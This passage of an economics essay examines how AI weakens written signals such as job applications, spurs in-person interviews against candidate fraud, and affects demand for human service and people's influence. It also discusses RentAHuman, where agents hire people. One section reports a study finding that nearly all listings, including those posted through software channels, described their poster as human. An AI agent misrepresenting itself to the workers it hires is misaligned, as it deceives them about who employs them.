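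If the company accepts a stand-in, or can't recognize one, the trip becomes a weaker signal of who is serious. Stand-ins could become easy to find, since online marketplaces already let AI agents hire people for errands. AI may also change what a trip costs. If agents keep a traveler's business running during the flight, a trip that used to cost 6 might cost 3, and the time-waster would go too. If AI makes an hour at the desk far more productive, the trip costs more because the traveler gives up more work. That makes it a stronger signal, until it costs more than 10 and even the serious partner stays at home. The cost also varies with people's wealth and circumstances. A rich time-waster may hardly notice the fare, while a keen applicant with small children may be unable to get away.

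### What happened to the written application

Job applications provide the best evidence that AI has spoiled a written signal. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied Freelancer.com, where freelancers bid on small coding jobs with a price and a short written proposal. They used a language model to score how closely each proposal addressed the job. Before such models spread, a proposal one standard deviation more tailored improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting the bid by $26, on jobs where bids ran from $30 to $250. Tailoring reflected effort, and workers who made the effort were more likely to finish the job. After the models spread, employers' willingness to pay for tailoring fell sharply, and tailoring no longer predicted who would finish.

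Galdin and Silbert then simulated a market in which proposals reveal nothing. Employers hire workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Able workers tend to have higher costs, so they do badly when they can compete only on price. Average pay falls by 5%. Employers lose almost nothing, because lower prices make up for weaker workers. If the simulation is right, able workers have the most reason to seek a new signal, and employers may feel little urgency to meet them in person.

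Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, used data on 5.8 million bids to study how employers on the same site behaved after it introduced a one-click AI letter writer in April 2023. The correlation between a tailored letter and a callback, meaning a private conversation with the employer, fell by 52%. It also fell for letters written without the tool, since employers couldn't tell the difference. Experienced employers discounted letters the most. The correlation between callbacks and workers' reputation scores, which reflect past reviews, rose by 22%.

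These employers replaced the letter with a track record, as one would expect when jobs cost about a hundred dollars and the workers live all over the world. It may be a poor replacement. Galdin and Silbert estimate that everything else employers can see about a worker, including reputation on the site, explains only about 3% of the variation in ability. Relying on track records also favors established workers over newcomers. But Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, pay or completed jobs, so the damage was smaller than in the simulation. They call this result preliminary, and their data end five months after the launch, when the tool had written about a sixth of letters.

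Some effort still showed, as workers who spent longer editing the AI's draft got more job offers, even when the researchers compared each worker only with themselves. Text that looks effortless can count against its sender. Willison (2026) quotes the investor Paul Graham, who says he has never knowingly finished an email that a person signed but AI wrote, because "It feels like being lied to". But Graham recognizes these emails by their hard-hitting journalistic style, so he may have finished others that imitated people better.

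### Why employers want to see people again

Recruiters now handle about 291 applications per hire, up from about 100 in early 2021, according to data from the recruiting firm Ashby reported by Axios (2026). At three minutes each, reading them takes more than 14 hours instead of 5. AI is probably not the only cause, since a weaker job market would also raise the number. Fortune (2025) describes applicants who send thousands of applications a day and arrive at interviews unsure what the company does.

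Employers have responded by meeting more candidates, according to several surveys. Greenhouse, which sells hiring software, reported in November 2025 that 39% of American hiring managers were holding more in-person interviews to check that candidates were genuine. *Is That Applicant Real?* (Employment Practices Solutions, 2026) cites a later Greenhouse survey of 1,347 recruiters and hiring managers in five countries, more than half of whom had added an extra human interview. The research firm Gartner (2025) said in October that 74% of organizations were turning to in-person interviews, and 81% to video interviews, to counter candidate fraud.

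These figures are weak evidence of a large shift back to meeting in person. Greenhouse and Gartner both sell help with the problem they describe. A manager who holds "more" in-person interviews may have gone from none to two, and an extra human interview can be by video. Some of the return would also have happened without AI. Ulster University, which surveys local graduate employers, describes face-to-face recruitment as re-emerging since the pandemic.

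The surveys of fraud need similar care. Greenhouse found that 65% of American hiring managers had caught applicants using AI deceptively, for example by reading from an AI-written script or appearing on a call with an AI-generated face or voice (a deepfake). In a separate survey of 3,000 candidates by Gartner (2025), 6% admitted to interview fraud, either posing as someone else or having someone pose as them. The first figure counts managers and the second counts candidates, but they are roughly consistent. If 6% of candidates cheat, a manager who interviews 20 people has a 71% chance of meeting at least one cheat. According to a press release on ace.media about a 2026 report on hiring tests, cheating with AI is much rarer than employers fear. Greenhouse also found that 36% of American job seekers had used AI to change their appearance, voice or background on a video interview, but most of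 them said they wanted to look more professional.

The rise in misconduct by job applicants is clearer than how common it is. Britain's Institute of Student Employers, or ISE (2026), found that 92% of employers had suspected or confirmed misconduct by student applicants, up from 78% in 2024. The most common kind was unauthorized use of AI in interviews and online tests. SHRM's *When Candidates Can Fake Skills in Real Time* lists software that produces answers during an interview call among the tools applicants use. In 2025, ISE reported that 30% of employers had no way to detect or deal with misconduct.

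In-person interviews help here mainly because the employer can watch the candidate, unlike the trip in the joint-venture example, which mattered because of its cost. An employer can pay the candidate's train fare and still see whether the right person turns up and can answer without help. A supervised test center could do the same, and one visit could serve fifty employers. If employers are bringing back in-person interviews mainly to check for fraud, that might support a modest number of short visits to strangers, but few lasting relationships.

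Gartner found that only half of candidates trusted that the jobs they were applying for were legitimate, and that 62% would be more likely to apply if the employer required an in-person interview. Gartner doesn't give their reasons, and some may just interview better in person. But an employer with no real vacancy would have little reason to book a room and give up a manager's afternoon, so requiring a meeting also signals to candidates that the job is real. On forklightning, Deming describes airlines sending a similar signal to their best customers, who are more likely to reach a human when they phone to change a flight. AI agents are better at complicated rerouting, but Deming thinks airlines offer these customers a human because it costs more. This signal requires a human but not a meeting, and it works only if customers can tell that the voice is human.

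Recruiters cannot meet 291 applicants for every vacancy, so they increasingly use machines to screen them first. Greenhouse's *63% of Job Seekers Have Faced an AI Interview* (2026) reports that this share rose 13 points in six months, and that 38% of candidates have abandoned an application because of an AI interview. Meeting the last five candidates can improve the choice among them, but it doesn't help a good candidate whom the machine has already rejected. Employers who distrust the screening may rely more on referrals, which would make it valuable to have met people before a vacancy opens.

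### Asking authors to explain themselves

Academics face a similar problem. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the program committee of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The conference's experimental rules for 2027 allow authors to use AI but limit each author to five submissions, make submissions public with the authors' names, and require a video for each paper in which an author explains the work.

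The video is more like Spence's degree than like the trip, because the effort it takes varies from person to person. Someone who understands a proof might record a good explanation in an hour, while someone who doesn't would first have to spend weeks learning it. The cap also gives authors more to lose with each submission, since a weak paper uses up one of five places. When names are public, a bad paper does some harm to its author's reputation too.

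None of this requires travel, but an author can read an AI-written script in a recording, and the audience can't interrupt. A live question would be a harder test because the author has to answer it at once. The rules also haven't kept submissions down. STOC's public list showed 1,665 in November 2026, compared with about 800 at earlier editions, and there might have been even more without the cap.

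### Proving that a person did the work

A buyer may want to know whether a person made something, which is separate from whether the seller is serious. McGurk and Khachaturov (2026), in *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets*, expect buyers to pay a premium for work they can verify as human. They argue that governments should therefore treat systems for verifying human work as labor market infrastructure rather than as a label for luxury goods.

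They adapt Spence's condition to such a label. It is informative only if

cost of faking > premium > cost of proving

Suppose buyers pay $30 more for a bowl that they know a potter made by hand. Documenting the work costs the potter $5 a bowl, and a factory that fakes the label expects to lose $50 a bowl in fines and reputation, so only potters use the label. If machine-made bowls become so common that the premium rises to $60, faking becomes profitable, and the label becomes worthless unless the penalties or the chance of detection rise too. McGurk and Khachaturov point out that better mimicry lowers the cost of faking while the premium rises, and both changes make the label less reliable. They add that AI producers can't use a human-made label without defeating the claim itself, but a buyer who never finds out still pays the premium.

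The cost of certification can shut out honest makers. If certification costs $500 a year, a potter who sells a hundred bowls a year pays $5 per bowl, while one who sells ten pays $50, more than the original premium. McGurk and Khachaturov accept that informal, migrant and low-income workers may be the least able to afford certification, even when their work depends most on a person.

Because people increasingly work with AI, one proposal is to certify whether a particular person's judgment, attention or responsibility is part of what the customer is buying, rather than label work only "human" or "machine". For therapy, someone would have to check that a person took a meaningful part. For a painting, they would check its origin, and for legal advice, who bears the risk if it is wrong. The proposal calls for records of how people did the work and which role each person played, without constant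 monitoring. Workers should be able to take their records from one platform to another, and outsiders should audit any system that scores how human someone's work seems. Otherwise the platform that certifies workers could keep most of the premium.

McGurk and Khachaturov also predict that, at first, rich buyers will rely on proximity, direct commissions and makers they know to check that work is human-made. Once imitations improve and more people want human-made work, certifying bodies and trusted brokers will take over. A collector who visits the studio today might trust a certificate in ten years. The proposal would therefore make human work more valuable but reduce one reason to meet the people who do it. Studio visits are also imperfect proof, since a potter can make one bowl in front of a guest and buy the rest.

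### Who has time to check

Catalini, Hui and Wu apply a similar argument to the whole economy in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026). They expect the cost of getting AI to do a task to keep falling, while the cost of checking the result stays high because checking takes human time. The amount people can verify then limits growth. Suppose a firm's AI agents draft 100 contracts a day and its lawyer can properly check four. If better agents draft 1,000, the firm can still rely on only four a day.

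The firm will be tempted to sign the others anyway. Catalini and colleagues think this temptation is the main danger, because the firm saves money immediately while the errors surface later and partly harm other people. They sort tasks by whether AI can do them cheaply and whether people can afford to check the results. A short piece of code is cheap both to write with AI and to check, which they think helps explain why such uses spread first. The risky tasks are those that AI does cheaply and nobody can afford to check. They also expect automation to remove the junior jobs in which people learn to check work well.

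Hiring fits part of this account. Applications now take almost no effort to produce, and 68% of American hiring managers told Greenhouse that they were more involved in hiring than a year earlier. But checking isn't always slow. A program can confirm that each step of a formal mathematical proof follows from the last, without taking up anyone's time. Catalini and colleagues argue that using AI to check AI creates false confidence, because the two systems may share the same blind spots. This objection is good when the checker is another model of the same kind, but weaker when the check is a measurement or an exact calculation.

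Even where people still do the checking, the bottleneck Catalini and colleagues describe is human attention and responsibility, which people can usually supply from a desk. The lawyer would not check more contracts by meeting the other side, and might check fewer. Catalini and colleagues expect firms to pay for secure records of where things came from and for someone who will insure the result. A client who relies on that insurance needs to know that the insurer can pay, and the insurer's accounts are better evidence of that than a meeting. But Catalini also expects more value to move to roles based on status, human connection and social coordination, according to MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow’s AI economy, what’s the role of humans?* (2026).

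### Showing seriousness without traveling

A trip is a wasteful signal because the 6 the traveler spends goes to the airline and the hotel. Suppose the company seeking a partner instead asks for a deposit of 5, which it returns if the partner completes the deal. A serious partner with a nine in ten chance of completing it expects to lose 0.5. A time-waster, who never intends to complete it, would lose all 5, more than the 4 they would gain from seeing the plans. The deposit separates the two as well as the trip did, at a twelfth of the expected cost to the serious partner.

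Partners who fly anyway may be getting something else from the visit, such as know-how or a better sense of the people. They may also not trust the company with the deposit, since it could call off the deal and keep the money. An escrow service could hold the deposit, but it would have to decide who had walked away, which is hard when two firms fail to agree. A lost plane fare raises no such dispute, and the company gains nothing from it, so it has no reason to encourage visitors it doesn't want.

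Other signals replace different parts of a meeting. An identity check can show that the person on the call is real and is the same person who starts the job, but it doesn't measure ability. A paid trial can show ability, as long as the employer either watches the work or doesn't care who did it. A track record shows both, but it takes time to build, as does trust from repeated dealings, so a newcomer may still have to travel to meet in person.

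People can bring AI into the room by wearing an earpiece or glasses that display answers. Gartner says that in-person and video interviews "may help catch fraud, but won't prevent it". An employer can collect everyone's devices at the door, as exam halls do, but a consultant can hardly ask a client to hand over their glasses at lunch. If AI help becomes a normal part of the job, an interview that bans it may also test the wrong skills. The ace.media press release makes this point about applicants who use AI to organize information or write well, since many employers want those skills.

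Hidden AI help makes a meeting a weaker test of what someone knows. People still have to travel to the meeting, though, so it can still show how much they want the deal. Meetings may therefore remain useful for showing commitment longer than for testing knowledge, and the gap grows if AI takes over the work. The average job in Cui and colleagues' data drew about 51 bids. An employer who can have AI build the website for a few dollars doesn't need to sort 51 freelancers by letters, reputations or interviews. The employer can test the AI system directly, and every copy of it will have about the same ability.

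Even after AI has taken over all the technical work, a company looking for a joint-venture partner still needs to know whether the people who control the other firm's money intend to see the project through. Testing the firm's software won't reveal that, but an expensive trip can be informative as long as people make such decisions. But almost every worker has to apply for a job at some point, while few people ever choose a business partner or commit a large investment. If AI did most paid work, showing up could remain an excellent signal, though hardly anyone would have a reason to send it.

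## Whether people will go on paying for human presence

Nearly everyone pays other people to serve them in cafés, clinics and classrooms. Once machines can do that work equally well, the jobs will last only if customers prefer a person and will pay enough extra to cover the wages. Imas expects many customers to do so, while Trammell expects them to find things they would rather buy. The evidence comes from a few experiments, surveys of household spending, and jobs that have already faced competition from machines.

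### What the experiments measured

Imas and Kristof Madarasz found that people would pay about twice as much for a product that some others couldn't have. Demand rose at every price as exclusion became more likely, and the median offer again nearly doubled, so the effect didn't come from a few enthusiasts.

But the product was the same whether or not others could have it, so nobody was paying extra for a person's involvement. A sneaker company could get the same effect by limiting a machine-made shoe to 500 pairs. The experiment shows that people enjoy having what others can't, and that gives them a reason to buy human work only if it is harder to copy.

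Imas and Graelin Mandel tested this in a second experiment, in which participants bid real money for a physical art print. They varied how much AI had contributed to the print and whether it was the only copy or one of many. Being the only copy raised the value of a human-made print by 44% and of an AI-made print by 21%. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Imas went further and said that the number of copies made no difference to the value of the AI print.

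Imas thinks people pay less for one of 500 human-made prints because it no longer feels like a connection with the artist, though bidders may also have been thinking about resale value. They never met the artist, so the experiment is about human presence without in-person contact. It is a poor guide to nursing or teaching, where customers get nothing they can keep or show off. The effect of scarcity may still carry over, because a nurse can sit with only one patient at a time while a chatbot can talk to a million people at once, and some patients may value attention more when it is scarce. Neither experiment measured what people would pay for attention.

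Imas also doesn't report whether richer participants paid a larger premium than poorer ones. His forecast depends on this, because he expects human work to take a growing share of spending as incomes rise.

### What richer households buy

To show how spending varies with income, Imas uses the Consumer Expenditure Survey, a US government record of what households buy. In 2022, the richest fifth of households spent about 4.3 times as much in total as the poorest fifth. The gap was much larger for in-person dining, entertainment and education, which he describes as having a strong human component.

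These categories are only loosely about human contact. In the survey, entertainment includes televisions and pet food as well as concert tickets, and restaurant meals include drive-through burgers. Tuition pays for a degree that employers recognize as well as for a teacher's company. Richer households also tend to have more working adults, who may eat out because nobody has time to cook. The survey shows that richer households buy more of the services that people currently provide, but not that human presence is the reason.

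Joachim Hubmer's finding that richer households favor labor-intensive goods has the same weakness. He divided spending into 362 goods and counted the labor in each one's whole supply chain, so the labor in a restaurant meal includes the dishwasher, whom diners don't see. He would have found the same pattern if the rich simply liked things that machines can't yet make well. Once machines could make those things well, the rich could keep buying them even if making them took hardly any labor. Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri's estimate of income effects helps even less, because it compares whole sectors.

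Even if the rich do pay for human company, Trammell argues that this wouldn't tell us what everyone will buy once they are equally rich. Suppose households with $50,000 spend 10% of it on human service and households with $200,000 spend 20%. If the poorer households' incomes rose to $200,000 and nothing else changed, their share would rise from 10% to 20%. But if new products meanwhile halved the share at every income level, it would stay at 10%.

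Imas expects new products to include new kinds of human service, because today's rich lean toward human service even though they have plenty of machine-made alternatives. He also cites what billionaires do with their time and money. But Patel pointed out on the podcast that Mark Zuckerberg, who hires martial arts instructors and dancers, keeps most of his wealth in Meta's stock.

Economists could test part of this with old spending surveys. The American survey has run continuously since 1980, so they could compare households from 1980 with today's households at the same real income. If today's households spend a smaller share on human service, new products have been drawing spending away from it. Economists would have to allow for the rising price of services, which can push up the share even when people buy less. The test would also cover only existing products, while Trammell's forecast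 depends on what AI will invent.

### Jobs that have already faced a machine

The Economic Innovation Group discussed Ozimek's essay in a podcast episode, *A Reason for Optimism in a New Age of Automation* (2026). The host, Cardiff Garcia, said AI cannot provide the human touch "by definition". AI cannot be a human pianist, for example, but that doesn't guarantee that people will pay to hear one. Ozimek is optimistic because many jobs have survived long after a machine could do them. They may have survived for reasons other than demand for the human touch, since a customer who pays for a service with a person in it may be paying for the person, for a pleasant place, or for someone to do a chore.

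Live music is probably the best example of people paying for human presence. In an essay for EIG, Ozimek counts more than 200,000 working musicians and composers in the United States, more than at any time since 1850, although recordings have been on sale since the 1890s. A bar owner who hires a mediocre band could play Johnny Cash recordings instead for almost nothing. The customers may come mainly to drink with friends, but the owner evidently thinks the band brings some of them in.

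However, a reader of the essay pointed out that the American population has grown more than four and a half times since 1900, while the number of musicians has grown only about two and a half times, so there are now little more than half as many musicians per person. Americans have become many times richer over that period, so if people simply bought more live music as they got richer, the number of musicians per person should have risen. Recordings seem to have outweighed the effect of income, as one would expect from Trammell's argument about new products. The total also includes composers and studio musicians, who may never be in the same room as their listeners.

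Waiters are a weaker example of people paying for human presence. Ziosk put tablets for ordering and paying on the tables of 125 Chili's restaurants in 2013, and thousands of restaurants now have them. The United States still has about 1.9 million waiters, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the number of jobs to fall by only 1% over the next decade. Ozimek says that, in theory, automation had replaced the waiter. But a tablet can't carry plates, clear tables or notice that a child has spilled a drink, so restaurants may still employ waiters largely for physical work. Restaurants also have less reason to replace waiters if tips make up a large part of waiters' income.

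Ozimek's better evidence is that expensive restaurants are less likely than cheap ones to use tablets, and often add staff to pull out chairs or advise on wine. He once ate at a restaurant where two men did nothing but open the front door and greet customers by name. Diners there are clearly paying for people, but they are also paying for a special evening out, and would probably not want the same service when picking up a pizza.

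Self-checkout has spread widely, but the country still has 3.2 million cashiers. This is weak evidence that shoppers want human company, because self-checkout has customers do the cashier's job rather than automating it. Someone with a full cart may go to the cashier to avoid scanning forty items. Online stores are the real automated alternative to shop staff, and many of the same customers are happy to buy from them without speaking to anyone.

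Starbucks customers could have been responding to several things. Of the changes that the chief executive credited, only the handwritten notes are about human contact, while the ceramic cups and better seats make the café a nicer place to sit. Hiring more baristas probably also shortened the wait. In *Why the AI job apocalypse (probably) won’t happen*, the New York Times columnist Ezra Klein notes that espresso machines have become common in homes without putting cafés out of business. A home machine replaces the coffee, but people who go out for one may want to get out of the house. Starbucks could find out how much the notes matter by writing them in some stores and adding seats in others.

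Some customers appear willing to pay to avoid dealing with a person. In Noahpinion's *AI's big messaging pivot*, Noah Smith says he has seen people pay extra for a driverless Waymo to avoid dealing with an Uber driver. These riders may also like the privacy, the smoother driving or the novelty. The journalist Jasmine Sun argues in *notes on AI, labor, and China* (2026) that most people overestimate the premium on human service. She observes that plenty of people, including wealthy ones, prefer Waymos to Ubers, telehealth to visiting a doctor, and Netflix to live theater.

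Of those three examples, only Waymo involves giving up the human, and few people ever took a taxi for the driver's company. A telehealth patient usually still talks to a human doctor, and most of what people watch on Netflix has human actors in it. In both cases, customers gave up being in the same place but kept the human. This suggests weaker demand for meeting in person, but not weaker demand for doctors or actors.

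### One percent of the economy or fifty million workers

Trammell and Imas start from very different estimates of how much human service people buy now. In his Forethought essay, Trammell uses the arts, entertainment and recreation sector, which makes up 1.1% of American GDP and pays wages equal to less than 0.6% of GDP. Imas counts nearly 50 million service workers, who hold roughly three in ten American jobs.

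Trammell's figure is a share of output and covers the few industries where a human performer is most obviously the product, though even these include casinos and golf courses. Imas's figure is a number of people, many of them low-paid. It includes everyone who works in a much wider set of industries, even hospital billing clerks and hotel laundry staff.

If Imas's 50 million workers earn $45,000 each on average, their pay totals $2.25 trillion, or about 7.5% of a $30 trillion economy. If customers value human presence in only a fifth of that work, the pay that depends on it is 1.5% of the economy, which is not far from Trammell's figure. If they value it in four fifths of the work, the share is 6%. Most of the disagreement about size is therefore about this fraction, which nobody has measured.

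Imas expects the human part of these jobs to become their main selling point once machines handle the rest. The service could then improve even as it employs fewer people. If a nurse spends a fifth of each shift comforting patients and machines take over everything else, one nurse can comfort five times as many patients. The hospital then needs only a fifth as many nurses to provide the same amount of comfort, and it needs as many as before only if patients want five times as much. They might well want much more than they get now, since hospital staff are often rushed, but it is hard to say how much.

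### Who could afford it

Sun's larger worry is that many people may end up doing service work in the homes of a few. Klein wrote that using AI had led him to rely on people more. A chatbot treated his symptoms as serious, so he saw his doctor, and cheap captioning led him to work with more video editors. Sun, a freelancer with a smaller budget, stopped seeing a therapist who had doubled the hourly rate and talked to Claude more. AI video tools also replaced the editor Sun might have hired. The two experiences are consistent, because AI can increase demand for human services among people who can afford them and reduce it among those who can't.

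Sun is unsure how AI will change work in the long term but raises the possibility that most people will end up as "handmaidens to the super-rich". Sun notes that thousands of service workers already commute into San Francisco to make salads and clean offices for tech workers. But the rich can use only so much of this help in a 24-hour day. The United States has about 130 million households. If each of the richest 1% employed ten people full time, that would create 13 million jobs, or about 8% of today's workforce. If half of all households instead paid for ten hours of human service a week, that would create about 16 million full-time jobs. Spreading demand across many households would employ more people, which is why Ozimek wants governments to redistribute the gains from AI.

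The jobs might also pay badly. Sun thinks that if too many people crowd into human service, wages could fall, as they have in China, where college graduates outnumber the jobs they want. Delivery riders there earn around $14 a day, but customers want speed from them, not company, so their pay is better evidence of what surplus workers earn than of what people will pay for human presence. China's "full-time children" are a closer example. These young adults move back home, and their parents and grandparents pay them for housework and company. Sun sees this as living off the older generation's savings, and it would last only as long as the savings did.

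Human contact alone doesn't seem to determine what a job pays in the United States. In 2024, the median registered nurse earned about $94,000 and the median childcare worker about $32,000, compared with about $50,000 for all workers. Both jobs involve caring for people in person, but nurses need a license and years of training, which limit how many people can do the work. Much of that training is in things that AI may learn. If AI took over the medical judgment and left nurses to provide the kindness, their pay would probably move toward that of childcare workers.

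Displaced workers also can't easily move into care. Sun recalls that when hospitals replaced steel mills as employers in parts of Pennsylvania, some steelworkers refused to retrain, and the new care jobs were poorly paid and as brutal as the factory work. Robots that did the lifting would make these jobs less brutal, but would also make it easier for employers to hire anyone willing to be pleasant.

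### Whether the taste will last

All the evidence so far comes from people who grew up being served by other people. Smith suspects that generations raised with AI tutors and chatbot companions will feel less need for the human touch. On the podcast, Imas repeated a common version of this argument, that people prefer human therapists only because they aren't yet used to AI ones.

Imas replied that people who care about dealing with other people are more likely to find a partner and have children, so natural selection should preserve or even strengthen that preference. Patel objected that this depends on how people reproduce in the future, and Imas said he wasn't making a prediction. Natural selection is also slow, while habits can change within twenty years. Someone could want a human spouse and human friends, and so have the preference that natural selection favors, while being content with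 a machine as a therapist, tutor or waiter.

Some people already accept machines in such roles. Most job applicants who could choose between a human and an AI interviewer chose the AI, and Therabot's users felt about as close to it as patients usually feel to a human therapist. But people rated the same sympathetic message lower when they thought a machine had written it. Even if a survey found that younger people mind machines less, they might come to value human company more as they got older, so researchers would have to follow the same people for decades to learn whether the difference lasts.

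Growing up with machines could also make human service more attractive. If Imas is right that people want what others can't have, a human tutor will seem more desirable once most children have an AI one. The preference for human service would then last mainly among people who could afford it, as Sun fears. Other people may never develop it. In a town that has never had a therapist, the first one many people talk to may be an AI, and they would have had no better experience to compare it with.

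### The numbers nobody has collected

Imas says that economists need a "Manhattan Project for data". O*NET, the American database of the tasks that make up each job, is out of date and of poor quality, and nobody knows how much demand for most services would change if their price fell. He proposes using conjoint analysis to find out what people would pay to keep a human in each part of a service. In this market research method, people choose between versions of a product that differ in several features, and researchers use the choices to estimate what each feature is worth to them.

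Suppose researchers used such choices to estimate what patients would pay for three versions of a clinic visit that all led to the same diagnosis, and got the following averages.

| Version of the visit | Average price patients would pay |
|---|---|
| A machine does everything | $60 |
| A person explains the diagnosis by video | $75 |
| A person explains the diagnosis in the room | $80 |

In this invented case, the average patient would pay $15 extra for a human and another $5 to be in the same room. If a person's time costs the clinic $25 a visit, a patient with these average preferences won't be seen by a person. But the $20 average could come from a fifth of patients who would pay $50 extra and four fifths who would pay $12.50. The clinic would then keep a person for the first group. If wages fell until the person's time cost only $10 a visit, it could offer one to everybody. The same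 preferences could therefore support a small, well-paid profession or, at lower wages, a much larger one.

Researchers would have to repeat the exercise with richer and poorer patients, since Imas's theory requires the premium to grow with income. They would also have to study the choices people actually make, since someone who says they want a human may still choose the machine because it is available the same day. Clinics, banks and airlines that already offer both probably have records of such choices, though they have little reason to publish them.

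Even a perfect survey would leave out Trammell's main concern because, as Patel pointed out on the podcast, nobody can measure how much people will want goods that don't exist yet. Patients can say what they would pay today for a kind word from a doctor, but not how much of that money they would rather spend on a drug or a form of entertainment that an AI system invents in 2045.

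## Whether being present gives people influence

A hospital may keep employing nurses because patients want a person at the bedside, yet never consult the nurses about its budget. In the past, though, being needed for work has often given people some say in how others treat them. Two works from 2025 argue that AI could break that link even if nobody intends it to.

### Why institutions have served people

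*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and states have served people fairly well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for example through votes, strikes and boycotts. Institutions also depend on people to do the work, pay the taxes and fight the wars, which limits how badly institutions can treat people. The paper argues that this dependence probably matters more, and that people overlook it because every society so far has had it.

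A government that orders its police to fire on a crowd, for instance, depends on officers who can refuse. If machines did the policing, that check would weaken, and the government might also be able to predict protests and prevent them.

This loss of influence can happen without any plot by AI systems. Firms replace staff because their competitors do, and governments automate offices because software is cheaper and more predictable than officials. Attempts to repair the damage can also make people more dependent. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people rely on the government more, while it relies on them less. Imas raised the same worry with Patel and saw an advantage in giving people shares in companies, because shareholders have property rights that don't depend on who wins the next election. However, it is hard to know which companies' shares will be worth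 having.

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares AI with oil. Drago and Laine think powerful organizations care about ordinary people because people bring in money or can threaten their hold on power. A government that lives on oil has less need of money from its people. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar income from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, just over $8,000 a person, and each had had the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, and the president's circle kept most of the money.

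The comparison also counts against the simplest version of the argument, since neither ruler needed his people's taxes, yet the two treated their people very differently. Norway did better than either country and has a national fund worth more than $300,000 a person. Drago and Laine attribute this to a strong democracy that existed before anyone found the oil.

People can also have influence without being needed for their work. Pensioners do little paid work, yet rich democracies typically spend more public money on pensions than on schools, because pensioners vote and younger voters expect to grow old. Being needed doesn't always give people influence, either. After the Black Death made labor scarce across Europe in the fourteenth century, English workers won higher wages, despite laws against it, partly by moving to better employers. In much of eastern Europe, landlords later tied peasants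 to the land. Historians disagree about why the regions diverged, but scarce workers did much better where they could leave.

So the argument is strongest for people who have neither an effective vote nor a way to leave. It also depends on AI continuing to improve. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress. If AI stalled while people still did important work, institutions would continue to need them.

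### Whether a wish for company is enough

Drago and Laine consider the objection that parents will always want human teachers. They reply that this demand may survive while the incentive to fund schools disappears, because governments and companies will no longer profit from educated workers.

This goes too far if people still earn money by serving one another. Suppose $10,000 of schooling helps someone become a better therapist, who then pays $1,500 more tax a year for 40 years. At an interest rate of 3%, those payments are worth about $34,700 today, so the government gains by funding the schooling. But if the government could earn 20% a year by buying machines instead, the same payments would be worth only about $7,500, and it would lose money on the schooling. If people still preferred human therapists, governments would keep some incentive to educate people, though very fast growth could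 outweigh it.

The bigger weakness is that the customers who want human company are mostly ordinary people. A government funded by taxes on data centers would lose little if every musician went on strike. Restrepo expects human work to last longest where it can stay small without slowing growth, and for the same reason, a strike in those jobs would do the least damage. Factories run short of parts within days or weeks of a dockworkers' strike, but a government can ignore a waiters' strike for months.

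Human contact could give people influence, as labor and taxes have, only if powerful organizations needed it for things they cared about. An energy company would have to listen to the people of the nearest town if it couldn't build a power station without their consent, given face to face. Musicians wouldn't gain that kind of influence over a company just because its customers like live music on Fridays.

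Kulveit and colleagues describe how people might thrive and still lose influence. Many Indigenous cultures in North America are livelier than ever in some respects, since modern tools help artists make more elaborate work and reach a wider audience. Yet Indigenous peoples have little power within the states that surround them. Similarly, an economy could be full of human tutors and concerts while AI-run companies decide where most of the land and energy goes. People might still live comfortably, but in Kulveit and colleagues' worse case, machines outbid them for land and energy until they struggle to afford necessities.

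### Working for an AI agent

Some people already offer to show up in person for AI agents. *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* (Becher, 2026) describes a marketplace that two software developers launched in February 2026. An agent searches profiles by location and hourly rate, books someone to collect a package or attend a meeting, and pays when the worker sends proof, such as a photo tagged with its location. Semafor reports that an agent helping to run a convention paid a person to deliver beer when supplies ran low.

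Someone who attends a meeting for an AI agent is as present as anyone else there, but can contribute only what the agent asks for. The worker is also in a poor position to object, because people seeking this work far outnumber the jobs. By Becher's count, more than 590,000 people had registered by March, for 11,300 jobs. A founder said that workers had completed about 5,500 jobs.

Outsiders found much less activity. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) reports 303 jobs in the public listings downloaded on February 20. Those jobs had 12,049 places for workers in total, exactly the number of "bounties" (jobs) the site's homepage advertised at the time. The listings had drawn 50,953 applications, but 35 of the 37 jobs marked as completed had no worker recorded. Only a third of the listings came through the channels built for software, so people may have posted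 many of the rest by hand.

A WIRED reporter offered to work for $5 an hour and earned nothing in two days, according to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*. Artificial Studio's *The AI story that was too good to be true* (2026) retells a report from the German newspaper *Die Zeit*, in which a researcher downloaded RentAHuman's data and found no bookings and more than 400,000 duplicates among 500,000 profiles. This contradicts the founder's figure, and Artificial Studio sells AI tools, so neither number is very reliable. RentAHuman's website advertises more than 787,000 profiles, which measures how many people want work rather than how many have it.

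Workers who do get a job may not know who they are working for. Mehta and Deshkumar found that 300 of the 303 listings described their poster as human, including every listing posted through the software channels. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent, and the Law Isn’t Ready* (2026) adds that an AI agent has no legal identity. An unpaid worker might have a claim against the agent's developer, the account holder or the platform, but the law hasn't settled which.

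An AI-run shop in San Francisco has been a better employer. The startup Andon Labs gave an AI agent called Luna $100,000, a store on a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. Blooloop reports that the agent chose the products, prices and opening hours, and hired staff after interviewing them by phone. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes attendants who greet customers, restock shelves and make the place feel human.

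The shop couldn't open without these attendants, and greeting customers is the kind of work that Imas expects to last. But the AI agent decides what they sell and, with some mistakes, when they work. Their security comes from Andon Labs, which Fortune (2026) reports formally employs two full-time workers with guaranteed pay and full legal protection. We can't infer how a large chain would behave from two people in an experiment run with publicity in mind. Shop assistants also rarely have much say under human managers, so the agent has perhaps taken more influence from the manager it replaces than from the staff.

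### Who can afford to refuse

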